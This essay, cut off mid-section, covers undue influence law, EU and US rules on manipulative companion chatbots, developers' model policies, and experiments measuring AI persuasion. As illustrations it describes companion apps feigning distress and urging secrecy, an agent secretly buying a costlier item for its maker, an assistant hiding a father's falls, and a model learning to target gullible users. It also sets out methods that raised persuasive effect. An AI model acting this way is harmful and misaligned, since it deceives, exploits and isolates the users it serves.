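Susan Osborn met her elderly neighbour Dennis Pritler when she found him in distress outside a supermarket and helped him home. Over the next eighteen months she shopped for him, visited him in hospital and saw to his meals. He offered her his savings three times, and she politely said nothing. In September 1999, back in hospital, he told her to cash in his investments and keep the money.

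Her son, a former bank branch manager, helped her do this. The investments came to £297,005, nearly 92% of the money Pritler could readily get at. Neither of them told him the total, or that selling would leave him owing almost £50,000 in tax with only about £27,000 in cash to pay it. He died two months later, and a cousin sued on behalf of his estate.

The trial judge found Osborn essentially truthful and decided that Pritler had acted spontaneously, without any pressure from her. The Court of Appeal accepted that Pritler had meant to give her the money, but set the gift aside. He knew neither its size nor its consequences and had received no advice, so the gift wasn't the result of "full, free and informed thought". Osborn's lawyer argued that her conduct had been blameless. The judges doubted this, because she had lied to the estate's solicitors after Pritler's death, but said they would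 have set the gift aside even if her conduct had been blameless.

Information alone would not have been enough. Lord Justice Ward quoted a legal textbook: "The problem is not lack of understanding but lack of independence." Pritler would have understood the gift better if Osborn had read him the exact figures, but he would still have been deciding with only the person who stood to receive it. Similarly, an assistant could give a user every relevant fact about its own premium plan, and the user would still lack an independent view of it.

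The most obvious way to rebut the presumption is to show that an independent and qualified person explained the gift and its effects to the giver. The adviser need not think the gift wise, since people are free to make unwise gifts. According to a note on *Etridge* in the Estates Gazette, a solicitor advising a wife should try to make sure that she understands the transaction, but does not have to approve of it.

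But courts may set a gift aside even when the giver had legal advice. They did so in the Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others*, where the giver's own solicitor had advised him before he signed. In *UKSC on undue influence* (2025), the lawyer Robert Stevens raises the more basic objection that a solicitor's explanation may change someone's mind in an ordinary relationship of trust, but people under undue influence are by definition not in one. If they go ahead with a plainly bad deal after a lawyer has explained it, that may be the lender's best sign that something is wrong.

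In *Etridge*, Lord Bingham thought that the right procedures would virtually eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife, but would only reduce the risk that he had overborne her. Advice seems to work well against ignorance but much less well against devotion or fear. Telling users that an assistant can make mistakes is an even weaker safeguard, because it explains nothing about the decision they face.

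### Overpersuasion and its seven signs

Undue influence can also happen between people with no close relationship. In June 1964, police arrested Donald Odorizzi, a California schoolteacher, on charges of homosexual activity that a court dismissed the next month. According to his complaint, he had gone forty hours without sleep when the school superintendent and his principal came to his apartment. They said they had his best interests at heart and there was no time to consult a lawyer. He signed after they told him that the district would dismiss him and publicize the arrest if he didn't resign at once.

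In the California Court of Appeal's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), the judges found no duress, because the school officials had a legal duty to begin dismissal proceedings and so had threatened nothing unlawful. They also found no relationship of trust between an employer and an employee who were negotiating the end of a job. But they held that the facts Odorizzi alleged could amount to undue influence, describing it as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". This resembles Noggle's account of pressure, in which people act against their better judgment. The judges didn't decide whether Odorizzi's allegations were true, only that he was entitled to try to prove them.

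Courts have looked for a mismatch between the pressure and the person's ability to resist it. Extraordinary pressure may be too much for anyone, but someone who is exhausted or grieving may be unable to resist even ordinary pressure. This weakness can be brief. In one case, a woman in a plaster cast signed away her injury claim for a small sum because she wanted to end a conversation with an agent who had spent two hours at her hospital bed.

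The judges listed seven signs that often accompany overpersuasion. In the imagined chat examples, a recently widowed man talks to a companion app that sells memberships.

| Sign | In Odorizzi's complaint | In a chat |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion at an unusual or inappropriate time | He had just left police custody and hadn't slept for 40 hours | The app brings up a lifetime membership just after he writes that he can't stop crying |
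| Completion in an unusual place | The officials came to his apartment | A payment button appears in a conversation that he opened for grief support |
| Insistence on finishing at once | He had to resign immediately | The app asks for his card number again after he has twice said that he wants to think |
| Extreme emphasis on the dangers of delay | The district would dismiss him and publicize his arrest | The app warns that by morning it may have lost every memory he has shared of his wife |
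| Several persuaders against one person | The superintendent came with the principal | A "membership adviser" and a "fellow widower" join the chat, and the same program writes for both |
| No advisers on the person's side | The complaint mentions nobody there to help him | The app suggests that he keep the purchase from his daughter |
| Statements that there is no time to consult advisers | The officials said he couldn't wait to see a lawyer | The app says that the offer will end before his solicitor's office opens |

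No single sign is enough, but several together may show that the persuasion was excessive. Counting the signs would work badly for assistants, because people often chat late at night and are nearly always alone. It would be better to count only the signs that the assistant creates or exploits. If it reminds Dana that she has to answer the firm by Friday, it is reporting a real deadline, whereas the companion app invented one. Users can also close the chat, while the woman in the hospital bed could not leave, although notifications may still reach them afterwards.

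The judges gave an example of fair persuasion. The superintendent could have called Odorizzi into his office a day or two later, explained the law and the planned charges, mentioned resignation as an alternative, and told him to consult anyone he liked and come back the next day. Odorizzi would have heard the same bad news and faced the same choice, but he would have had little ground for complaint.

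The judges also warned against using the doctrine to escape a bad bargain. A woman who buys an unfashionable dress can't return it because the saleswoman used all her wiles, and a man who buys desert land after hearing a glowing forecast can't cancel the purchase when the city grows in another direction.

A court that looked only for the seven signs would miss much of what happened to Miss Allcard and Pritler. Nobody hurried them. Pritler thought about his gift for nearly a year, and the trial judge counted that in Osborn's favour. Lord Justice Ward replied that Pritler had been in the same relationship with Osborn the whole time. A lonely user could likewise offer something to a companion app after months of use, without the app having sent a message that looks like pressure.

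### An assistant's influence and a company's gain

Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, point out that courts have generally applied the doctrine to influence between humans. AI systems aren't sentient and pursue purposes that humans have set, so it is unclear who holds the influence. Suppose a man talks to a companion app every night for a year, then pays its maker £20,000, most of his savings, for a lifetime membership. He trusts the app, which has no money to return and no conscience for a court to bind, and he may never have thought about the company.

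The older cases partly answer this. The judges in *Allcard* didn't require a wrongful intention, so the app's possible lack of intentions matters less here than in most philosophical accounts of manipulation. Bowen wanted to bind the conscience of the recipient, which here is the company. The payment plainly calls for an explanation. The company would then have to show that Dana's father had thought about it fully and freely, and a record of him clicking "I agree" would be weak evidence of that.

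The harder step is to treat his trust in the app as trust in the company. A court might do so because the company designed the personality he trusts and decides what it may sell. But customers don't ordinarily have a relationship of trust with a business, and many users know that an app's maker wants their money. Much would depend on how the company presented the app and how far he relied on it. Some users treat a model as an authority over their lives, and ascendancy would be much easier to show in their cases.

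The money often goes to someone other than the person who exerted the influence. The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025) concerned a woman whose partner had persuaded her to join him in a £384,000 mortgage. The bank knew that £39,500 of it would pay off his own car loan and credit card, and it later tried to take the house. The court held that when a bank can see that more than a trivial part of a non-commercial joint loan will pay one borrower's debts, it must take precautions to make sure the other borrower understands the risk. This bank had not done so, so she could have the mortgage set aside as against the bank.

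A care agency might also benefit from an assistant's influence over Dana's father. An agency that secretly paid the assistant's maker to recommend it would have known more about the risk than the bank did, while one that only received a booking could not have seen the conversation. But the rule in *Waller-Edwards* concerns loans involving people in personal relationships, and a court would have to extend it a long way to cover paid recommendations.

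### Small contracts and unnoticed influence

In *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* (February 2026), Faraoni uses contract law to ask whether contracts signed under the influence of AI manipulation are valid, and compares manipulation by AI with manipulation by humans. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques, but it doesn't apply in the United Kingdom, and people will sign contracts under such influence whether or not a ban exists. Faraoni's earlier thesis, *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology* (2024), concentrates on systems that find patterns in people's data and use them to influence their decisions without their awareness.

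That lack of awareness is a serious obstacle to claiming undue influence. Pritler's cousin could point to four large cheques, but someone whom an assistant has steered towards a slightly worse insurance policy has no comparable evidence and probably doesn't know there is anything to complain about. Tjong Tjin Tai adds in *Contract Law and Persuasive Design* that contract law generally permits influence through presentation and sales skill, but has hardly any theory of why it does so or where the limits should be.

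In *The Unbearable Narrowness of Undue Influence*, Keren (2023) argues that courts should extend the doctrine to every kind of contractual manipulation, old or new. Keren says that digital techniques exploit psychological weaknesses that all humans share. This is true, but it makes the extension hard to limit. If exploiting a weakness that everyone has is enough for a claim, nearly anyone who has ever responded to an advertisement has one. Courts would need a further requirement, such as that the seller used information about the particular buyer's weaknesses.

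Undue influence is also harder to establish when the transaction is small. A £20,000 membership calls for an explanation, but a £12 subscription that the app obtained in the same way doesn't. If the same trick leads a million people to pay £12 each, they lose £12 million in total, yet hardly any of them would find it worth going to court. Judges developed the doctrine for large, individual transactions, so it suits a case about one person's savings better than a small loss spread over a whole user base.

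### Proposals for a duty of loyalty

A fiduciary must put another person's interests first within a certain role, as a solicitor must for a client. If companies owed users such a duty, a company could breach it before a user entered a ruinous contract.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to find an item for less than $500. The agent finds one at $425 and another at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the agent's maker has a deal with that seller. The user is happy to have paid less than $500 and never learns of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty.

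Marks (2026), in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, argues that courts can already impose fiduciary duties on deployers, the companies that put an AI system in front of users. Marks thinks an older proposal to treat digital platforms as "information fiduciaries" failed because platforms had no defined purpose, and users neither really delegated tasks to them nor became vulnerable by trusting them. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, which encourages all three conditions.

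Whether a duty exists would depend on how the company markets and designs the system, what the system says about itself, and how users actually rely on it. Marks thinks an assistant can create the duty through its own speech. If it tells Dana's father that it will always look after his interests, the company may have to make that true. The duty would cover only what the system took on in practice, so a medical chatbot's maker wouldn't become his doctor. Within that scope, the company would owe three things:

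- Loyalty, which would rule out kickbacks, self-dealing and exploiting emotional reliance.
- Care, meaning competence that matches what the company built the system to do.
- Confidentiality, so that the company couldn't sell or disclose what he told it without permission.

The company could not use its standard terms to escape these duties. *Designing Loyalty*, an August 2026 policy brief from Stanford HAI, also recommends a duty of loyalty for developers and deployers of consumer agents, particularly in areas such as finance and health care. Erickson's *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes fiduciary duty as a principle for designers as well as a legal standard.

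The main objection is that too many parties shape an assistant's behaviour. *AI Agents are not ready* contrasts a human agent, who acts for an identifiable principal, with an AI agent, whose behaviour depends on trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users. Marks would hold the deployer liable, which gives the user someone to sue. But a deployer may not know about a bias that another company introduced in training, and the user may not be able to tell which company caused it.

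Enforcement is also difficult. Kolt (2026) warns that the usual ways of keeping agents loyal, such as incentives, monitoring and penalties, may not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. For example, nothing looks wrong about the purchase by the buyer who paid $450, so someone would have to inspect the agent's search results to discover the disloyalty.

Loyalty also doesn't guarantee honesty. The assistant that hid the falls from Dana because it thought they would mislead her took no kickback and was trying to help her. A duty of loyalty that mainly forbids self-dealing might not cover what it did. To prohibit well-meant manipulation, courts would have to add a duty of candour, as they already do in some relationships where one person manages another's affairs.

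### When there is nothing to give back

Suppose that after a year of conversations with an assistant, Dana has turned down the job and now puts her family first. The assistant did not lead her to make a gift or sign a contract, so a court applying undue influence has nothing to set aside. Similarly, a judge who orders a sisterhood to return someone's money cannot restore the years that person spent in it. A fiduciary duty might support a claim against the company, but a court could hardly restore Dana's old values.

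The cases still help us judge such a change because they point to facts that a transcript of the assistant's words may not contain. The same sentence may affect Dana far more if it comes from a constant companion than from a stranger. It also matters whether she had other people to talk to, whether she understood what she was giving up, and who gained from her decision. A reviewer who looked only for guilt trips and false claims would find nothing wrong with a gentle, truthful app, even if her father now talked to no one else.

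The requirement that something call for an explanation must be applied more carefully to values than to money. Lindley tested large gifts against the "ordinary motives on which ordinary men act". Applying that standard to values would make any unusual conviction suspect, including a sincere religious vocation or Ines's new concern for lobsters. An unexpected change of values is only a reason to check how the person came to it and what safeguards they had.

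Some of those safeguards are easy to build. Before Dana's father pays £20,000, the app could tell him what share of his savings that is, suggest that he discuss it with Dana or an adviser, and refuse to take the money until the following week. A second chatbot from the same company wouldn't count as independent advice. If he had stopped speaking to everyone else, even a good adviser might not be enough, and the company would do better not to sell him the membership.

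## Rules on manipulation in statutes and developers' policies

Judges consider undue influence after someone has given away money or land. Legislators and AI developers write rules in advance, so they need to describe manipulation in terms a company can apply while designing a product.

Suppose the user of a companion app types, "I'm off to bed," and the app replies, "Already? I'll be sitting here alone in the dark until you come back. Please, just ten more minutes." Mia, who is fifteen, and Owen, who is fifty and recently widowed, both get messages like this most nights and usually stay for another hour. Real companion apps send such messages, and researchers have measured how much longer people keep talking after receiving them.

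### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans a short list of practices. The bans took effect in February 2025, and from August 2025 companies that broke them could be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which first appeared in February of that year, explain how the Commission reads both bans. They do not bind the courts. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the conditions for a breach of Article 5(1)(a), all of which must hold:

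1. A company puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision that the person would not otherwise have made.
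4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission also expects a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm, which the Forum treats as a fifth condition.

An image that flashes past too quickly for a viewer to notice is a subliminal technique. Manipulative techniques exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make someone easier to influence. The ban can apply even if people notice the technique but can't resist it, whereas Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that manipulation must be hidden. The app's plea could therefore count as manipulative under the ban even though Owen recognizes the tactic.

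Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the distortion must also go beyond "lawful persuasion". Persuasion is lawful if it is transparent and respects the person's autonomy. It may appeal to emotion if the information is accurate, so an assistant may tell Dana that her father is afraid of being alone if that is true. The app's plea fails this test because it falsely claims that someone is sitting in the dark. It is less clear how much transparency the Commission expects. The silence about her father's falls, for example, involved no false statement but was hardly transparent.

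A minor influence isn't enough. EU consumer law usually considers how a practice would affect an average consumer, but the Forum points out that this test may not help when a system writes its messages for one person. An average adult might laugh at the plea, but Owen may be more easily swayed by it because he has just lost his wife.

### Why a company need not intend to manipulate

The phrase "purposefully manipulative" suggests that someone must act with a purpose. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads the guidelines as requiring that the provider or deployer intend to cause significant harm. The Forum, by contrast, reads them as banning systems that manipulate people even if the company had no such intention, unless the result was incidental and the company had taken appropriate steps to prevent it.

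The Forum's reading fits the Article better. The Commission's original proposal covered only systems meant to change behaviour, and legislators later added the words "or the effect", which would add little if a company also had to intend the harm. The difference matters for models that learn from users' approval. Williams and colleagues trained one that learned to single out gullible users without being instructed to. If intent were necessary, a company could release such a model and escape the ban by not checking what the model had learned.

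Under the guidelines, a chatbot that unintentionally misleads people by making up facts is not using a prohibited technique, as long as its provider has warned users that this can happen.

Privacy World also suggests that the guidelines may permit manipulation for the user's own benefit. That seems right in many cases, because the Act's harm condition isn't met, whatever the company's intentions. The Commission gives the example of a music service that detects listeners' moods and chooses songs to match, while avoiding too much depressing material. A running coach that shames a willing client out of bed would probably be lawful too. The Act permits a good deal of process harm when serious outcome harm is unlikely.

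### Significant harm and slow effects

The harm may be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission judges whether it is significant by its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, how vulnerable the affected people are, and whether the effects accumulate. One late night would not qualify, but it very likely would if Mia stayed up late for six months, failed at school and became depressed.

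Article 5(1)(b) applies when a system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even if it uses no subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. The Commission's examples include a toy that keeps children playing by setting them increasingly risky challenges, and a therapy chatbot that steers people with cognitive disabilities towards expensive medical products. The ban covers Mia because of her age. Owen's grief and loneliness are not among the listed vulnerabilities, so he would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), which also covers the exploitation of other weaknesses.

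Critics doubt that these conditions suit long relationships with chatbots. Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the Act's drafters did not have such relationships in mind. A companion chatbot may remember that a child was lonely yesterday, say it missed her, and invite her back whenever she feels misunderstood. No single message looks harmful, but after months of them she may depend on the app and see less of other people.

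The Commission has partly answered this objection by counting cumulative effects. Proof is a harder problem because lonely people are more likely to use companion apps. An investigator would have to show that the messages, and not the earlier loneliness, made the child withdraw, and the company holds the transcripts that might show which it was.

Some slow effects may not count as harm. The lonely man who came to think friendship overrated may be healthy, no poorer and content. The guidelines extend the ban on subliminal techniques to influence on how people form values and opinions, a criterion the Forum calls highly subjective. But Article 5(1)(a) still requires a distorted decision and significant harm, so a change in values alone is not enough.

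### What the EU may add

The guide *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices* describes a ban on AI-generated child abuse material, including images of children who don't exist. It still gives Article 5(1)(a) with its thresholds for distortion and harm. Two proposals from autumn 2026 would make larger changes for companion apps, but neither is law yet.

The Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September. Article 14 would require providers of AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Nobody would have to prove that the dependency had already done significant harm. The article fits Mia's case much better than the AI Act does, but Roeingh thinks providers will struggle to predict when ordinary attachment will become dependency. The proposal would also stop these systems from using a minor's past conversations,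 except where safety requires it. Memory makes an artificial friend more convincing, but a chatbot also needs it to follow up with a child who mentioned suicide the night before.

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November, would protect adults as well. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would forbid any trader to run an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The existing ban in the EU's Digital Services Act covers only online platforms. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases, and the rules would apply twelve months after the law enters into force.

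The proposal would also ban ten design tricks outright. One is repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), which also notes that the proposal recognizes that continuing to use a service can be a commercial decision. If Owen says good night and the app asks him three times to stay, it may be breaking this rule even though he buys nothing. A leaked draft, summarized in Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, also listed presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, which guilt trips often do.

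Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive use, including some interactions with AI. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. But companies would mostly just have to offer an off switch. The Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, expects confusing menus like those for website cookies. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in to these features instead. An off switch also seems a weak remedy for Owen, because the people most attached to an app's affection are probably the least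 likely to switch it off.

The proposal defines vulnerability more broadly than Article 5(1)(b). It includes a misfortune grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment, which could cover a recent bereavement. Ordinary loneliness or exhaustion might not be grave enough.

### Washington's list and Oregon's shorter one

In March 2026, two American states instead passed laws listing techniques that companion chatbots may not use on minors. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

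The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) applies its list when an operator, the company offering the chatbot, knows that a user is under 18 or directs the chatbot at minors. The operator must then take reasonable measures to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques", which cause the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. The law gives eight examples:

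1. Prompting the user to come back for companionship or emotional support.
2. Praising the user excessively, in a way designed to create attachment or prolong use.
3. Imitating a romantic partner or building a romantic bond.
4. Simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a chat, use the app less or delete the account.
5. Producing output designed to isolate the user from family or friends, or to make the user rely only on the chatbot for emotional support.
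6. Encouraging a minor to keep things from parents or other trusted adults.
7. Making statements designed to discourage breaks or suggest that the minor needs to return often.
8. Asking for gifts, purchases or other spending as the price of keeping the relationship going.

The plea to Mia clearly uses the fourth technique. Nobody has to show that she lost sleep, that her decision was uninformed or that the company meant to exploit her. A single plea that a good filter missed might not be a breach, because the law requires only reasonable measures, but a company that designed its app to plead would have little defence.

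Owen gets none of this protection. The app must tell him that it isn't human at the start of the conversation and at least every three hours, and it must have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide or self-harm. Neither requirement prohibits messages that plead with him to stay.

Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) defines a companion more narrowly than Washington's law does. It covers only systems that are designed to simulate a relationship and that do so by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal dialogue. Washington's definition requires only human-like responses and the ability to sustain a relationship across several interactions, so it may cover more general-purpose assistants.

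When an Oregon operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to prevent three further practices by the companion. The first is giving rewards or affirmations to maximize the time the user spends with it. The second is responding to an attempt to leave with unsolicited distress or other efforts to arouse guilt or sympathy, and the plea to Mia breaks this rule. The third is misrepresenting its identity, capabilities or training data. Unlike Washington's list, these three do not mention secrets from parents, isolation from friends or spending to keep the relationship alive.

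The states also differ on what a user can recover. An Oregon user who suffers a loss or other injury can claim at least $1,000 for each violation. Washington sets no minimum, but Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that the state's consumer protection law may allow triple damages. California's older law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, has no comparable ban on manipulative techniques. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that California's extra duties towards minors arise only when the operator actually knows the user's age.

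### Are the terms too vague?

Before the final vote, Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) objected that the bill did not define "excessive praise" or "suggestive dialogue". Both phrases stayed in the final text. The foundation, a libertarian think tank, expected disputes over tone, context and intent, and feared that companies would block harmless conversations to avoid being sued. It also warned that uncertainty about users' ages would push companies to collect more personal data. Pinto and Nalaschi (2026), writing for a law firm's privacy team, also called some of the bill's terms ambiguous and undefined.

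The objection is strongest against the rule on praise. If Mia writes her first short story and the app calls it wonderful, a parent reading the chat could not tell whether the company designed the praise to keep her online, though the company's internal tests might reveal it. The objection is much weaker against the ban on feigned distress, because a tester can type "I'm leaving" a thousand times and read the replies. The rule on secrets is almost as easy to test.

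Some examples may instead be clear but too broad. Suppose Mia tells the app that she has been thinking about hurting herself. The app gives her the number of a crisis line and asks her to check in tomorrow. It has now prompted her to return for emotional support, which is the first technique on Washington's list, yet the same law requires the app to respond to such messages. A court could reconcile the two duties by holding that a safety check isn't manipulative, but it would need a definition of manipulation that the list doesn't supply.

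Reason Foundation recommended objective rules about product features, and a defence for companies that disclose that their chatbot is an AI, prevent it from posing as human and refer suicidal users to help. Under the proposed wording, however, the defence would not apply to the provisions on suggestive dialogue and manipulative techniques, whose terms the foundation criticized most.

### Anthropic's constitution

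Developers also write rules for their own models. Anthropic trains its assistant, Claude, on a document it calls a constitution, published in January 2026 for its general-access models. Under it, Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and may not exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass a person's rational agency. This prohibition is close to the definition of manipulation that Akbulut and colleagues use, and it applies even when no harm follows.

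The constitution also rules out hidden agendas and false impressions created through selective framing. Anthropic suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. This test should catch a secret sales commission. It may work less well for sincere paternalism, since an assistant that thinks it was right to hide the father's falls might be comfortable disclosing afterwards that it hid them. The constitution also tells Claude to share relevant information by default, which gives Dana some protection that the disclosure test does not.

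Companies that build products on Claude can change its name and personality and restrict the subjects it discusses. They may not turn it against its users, such as by having it create false urgency, make threats or exploit their emotions. If the companion app ran on Claude and its maker wrote "beg users to stay" into the system prompt, Claude should refuse to beg either Owen or Mia.

Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who wants working code may not want to learn programming. Claude can give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, but it should also help them find other sources of support. It should not try to maximize engagement or reliance. Endorsement is an attractive standard because it lets users decide what they want help with, but after a year of tender messages, Owen might sincerely endorse his dependence on the app.

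### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version dated 18 December 2025 gives each rule a level of authority. Companies and users can change many of the defaults, but they can't override rules at the highest level, which OpenAI calls root.

The Model Spec forbids the assistant to steer users to pursue its own agenda, including through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. The assistant also may not adopt revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. These rules deal well with an assistant that has its own hidden aim, but they don't settle whether the plea to Owen is allowed, because the app's maker is the one who wants to keep him talking.

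A section that OpenAI added in October 2025 is more useful here because it discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The model can still be warm towards Owen and talk with him about his wife, but it would conflict with the section if it used his loneliness to plead with him not to go to bed. The section is root-level, so the maker's instructions can't override it. In December, OpenAI added principles for teenagers that favour offline relationships and support from trusted people, which give Mia extra protection.

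Anthropic asks whether an emotional appeal is accurate and relevant, while OpenAI puts more weight on its rules about agendas and reliance. A truthful appeal could therefore pass Anthropic's test for manipulation and still count against a model under OpenAI's rules. For example, an app might correctly tell a user that it is the only one he has talked to all week and that he will feel worse once he logs off. OpenAI's section on reliance addresses this directly. Under Anthropic's constitution, the better objection is that Claude shouldn't foster reliance that the user wouldn't endorse.

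### Google DeepMind's capability threshold

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, and the company plans stronger security and safeguards for models that reach them. The September 2025 version added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause harm on a severe scale.

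The framework therefore measures what a model could do if misused. It doesn't cover which emotional appeals the model may make, whether it should follow a company's hidden instructions or how it should treat a user who relies on it. A model could plead with Owen every night and remain below the threshold. A model could also exceed the threshold without ever pleading unprompted, if it were very good at manipulating voters on request. The changes in belief and behaviour that Akbulut and colleagues measured are relevant to this threshold.

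In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its framework for severe risks and left the subject to the Model Spec and its usage rules.

### Technique, intent, harm and protection

| Rules | Technique | Intent | Harm | Who is protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Not needed if the effect is a material distortion | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Everyone |
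| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting a listed vulnerability by any method | Not needed if the effect is a material distortion | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | People vulnerable through age, disability or social or economic situation |
| Washington | Eight examples, such as feigned distress when a user leaves | Three examples refer to what the output is "designed" to do | None needed for a breach | Known minors and users of chatbots directed at minors |
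| Oregon | Engagement rewards, guilt or distress at leaving, misrepresentation | The rule on rewards refers to their purpose | None needed for a breach, but a user must show an injury to sue | Users whom the operator knows or has reason to believe are minors |
| Anthropic's constitution | Exploiting weaknesses, bypassing rational agency, inaccurate or irrelevant appeals | No company intent needed | None needed | All users |
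| OpenAI's Model Spec | Steering by manipulation or concealment, encouraging isolation or reliance | The rule on steering refers to the assistant's own agenda | None needed | All users, with extra rules for teenagers |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Any method that changes beliefs and behaviour substantially | Assumes that someone misuses the model | Severe harm on a large scale | The public |

Rules that don't require harm can stop the plea before Mia loses a term's schooling, but they must describe the technique precisely enough not to ban honest support. Lists of techniques are the clearest such rules, but also the easiest for companies to get around. For example, the app might instead say, "Before you go, there's something about me I've never told anyone." This message expresses no distress and asks for no sympathy, so Oregon's rule on leaving probably doesn't cover it. Washington's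 seventh example might, if the company designed the message to discourage breaks. A general ban on exploiting psychological weaknesses covers the message more readily, but someone then has to judge whether curiosity is a weakness here or a good reason to keep talking.

Owen depends most on developers' policies, which outsiders are least able to enforce. The American laws mainly require that he be reminded he is talking to a machine, and the AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only where significant harm is involved. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules would forbid the plea outright, but the app's maker can avoid them by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. A written rule also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. The Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw.

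## Experiments in which the model argues a case

Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation depends on how much a model could change what people believe and do. Researchers measure this by telling a model which side to argue and asking people for their opinions before and after they talk to it.

### Measuring a change of mind

Suppose a thousand people rate their agreement with a plan to build more nuclear power stations, from 0 to 100, and average 50. Researchers split them into two groups at random. One group spends ten minutes with a model that argues for the plan, and its average rises to 61. The other group talks to a model about a non-political topic, and its average rises to 51. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two final averages, 10 points.

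People's answers can drift when they see a question twice, so without the comparison group the researchers would have reported a change of 11 points. A follow-up weeks or months later shows how much of the change lasted.

An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone came to support the plan slightly more, or that a fifth of the group moved by 50 points and the rest did not change.

### What makes a model more persuasive

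Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used this design with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions 41% to 52% further than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The researchers wanted to know which features of a model or its instructions add most to the effect.

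| Lever | Comparison | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's post-training | GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Training for persuasion | Open models with and without a system that picks the most persuasive reply | 2.3 |
| Prompting | "Give facts and evidence" against "be as persuasive as you can" (paraphrased) | 2.3 |
| Model scale | Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
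| Personalization | With and without information about the person | 0.4 |

The second lever was post-training, the training that a model gets after it has learned to predict text. The researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would persuade a person. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points to the effect of models that large companies had already trained heavily.

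The instruction to give facts made the model more persuasive than seven other prompts did, including one for storytelling. Two techniques that campaigners value, moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values) and deep canvassing (drawing people out about their own experiences), did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains much of this. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a persuasive effect about 0.3 points larger, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between experimental conditions. This is a correlation, and a prompt that produces more facts may also change other things about a reply, but the correlation held across prompts, models and training methods.

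### More claims, fewer of them true

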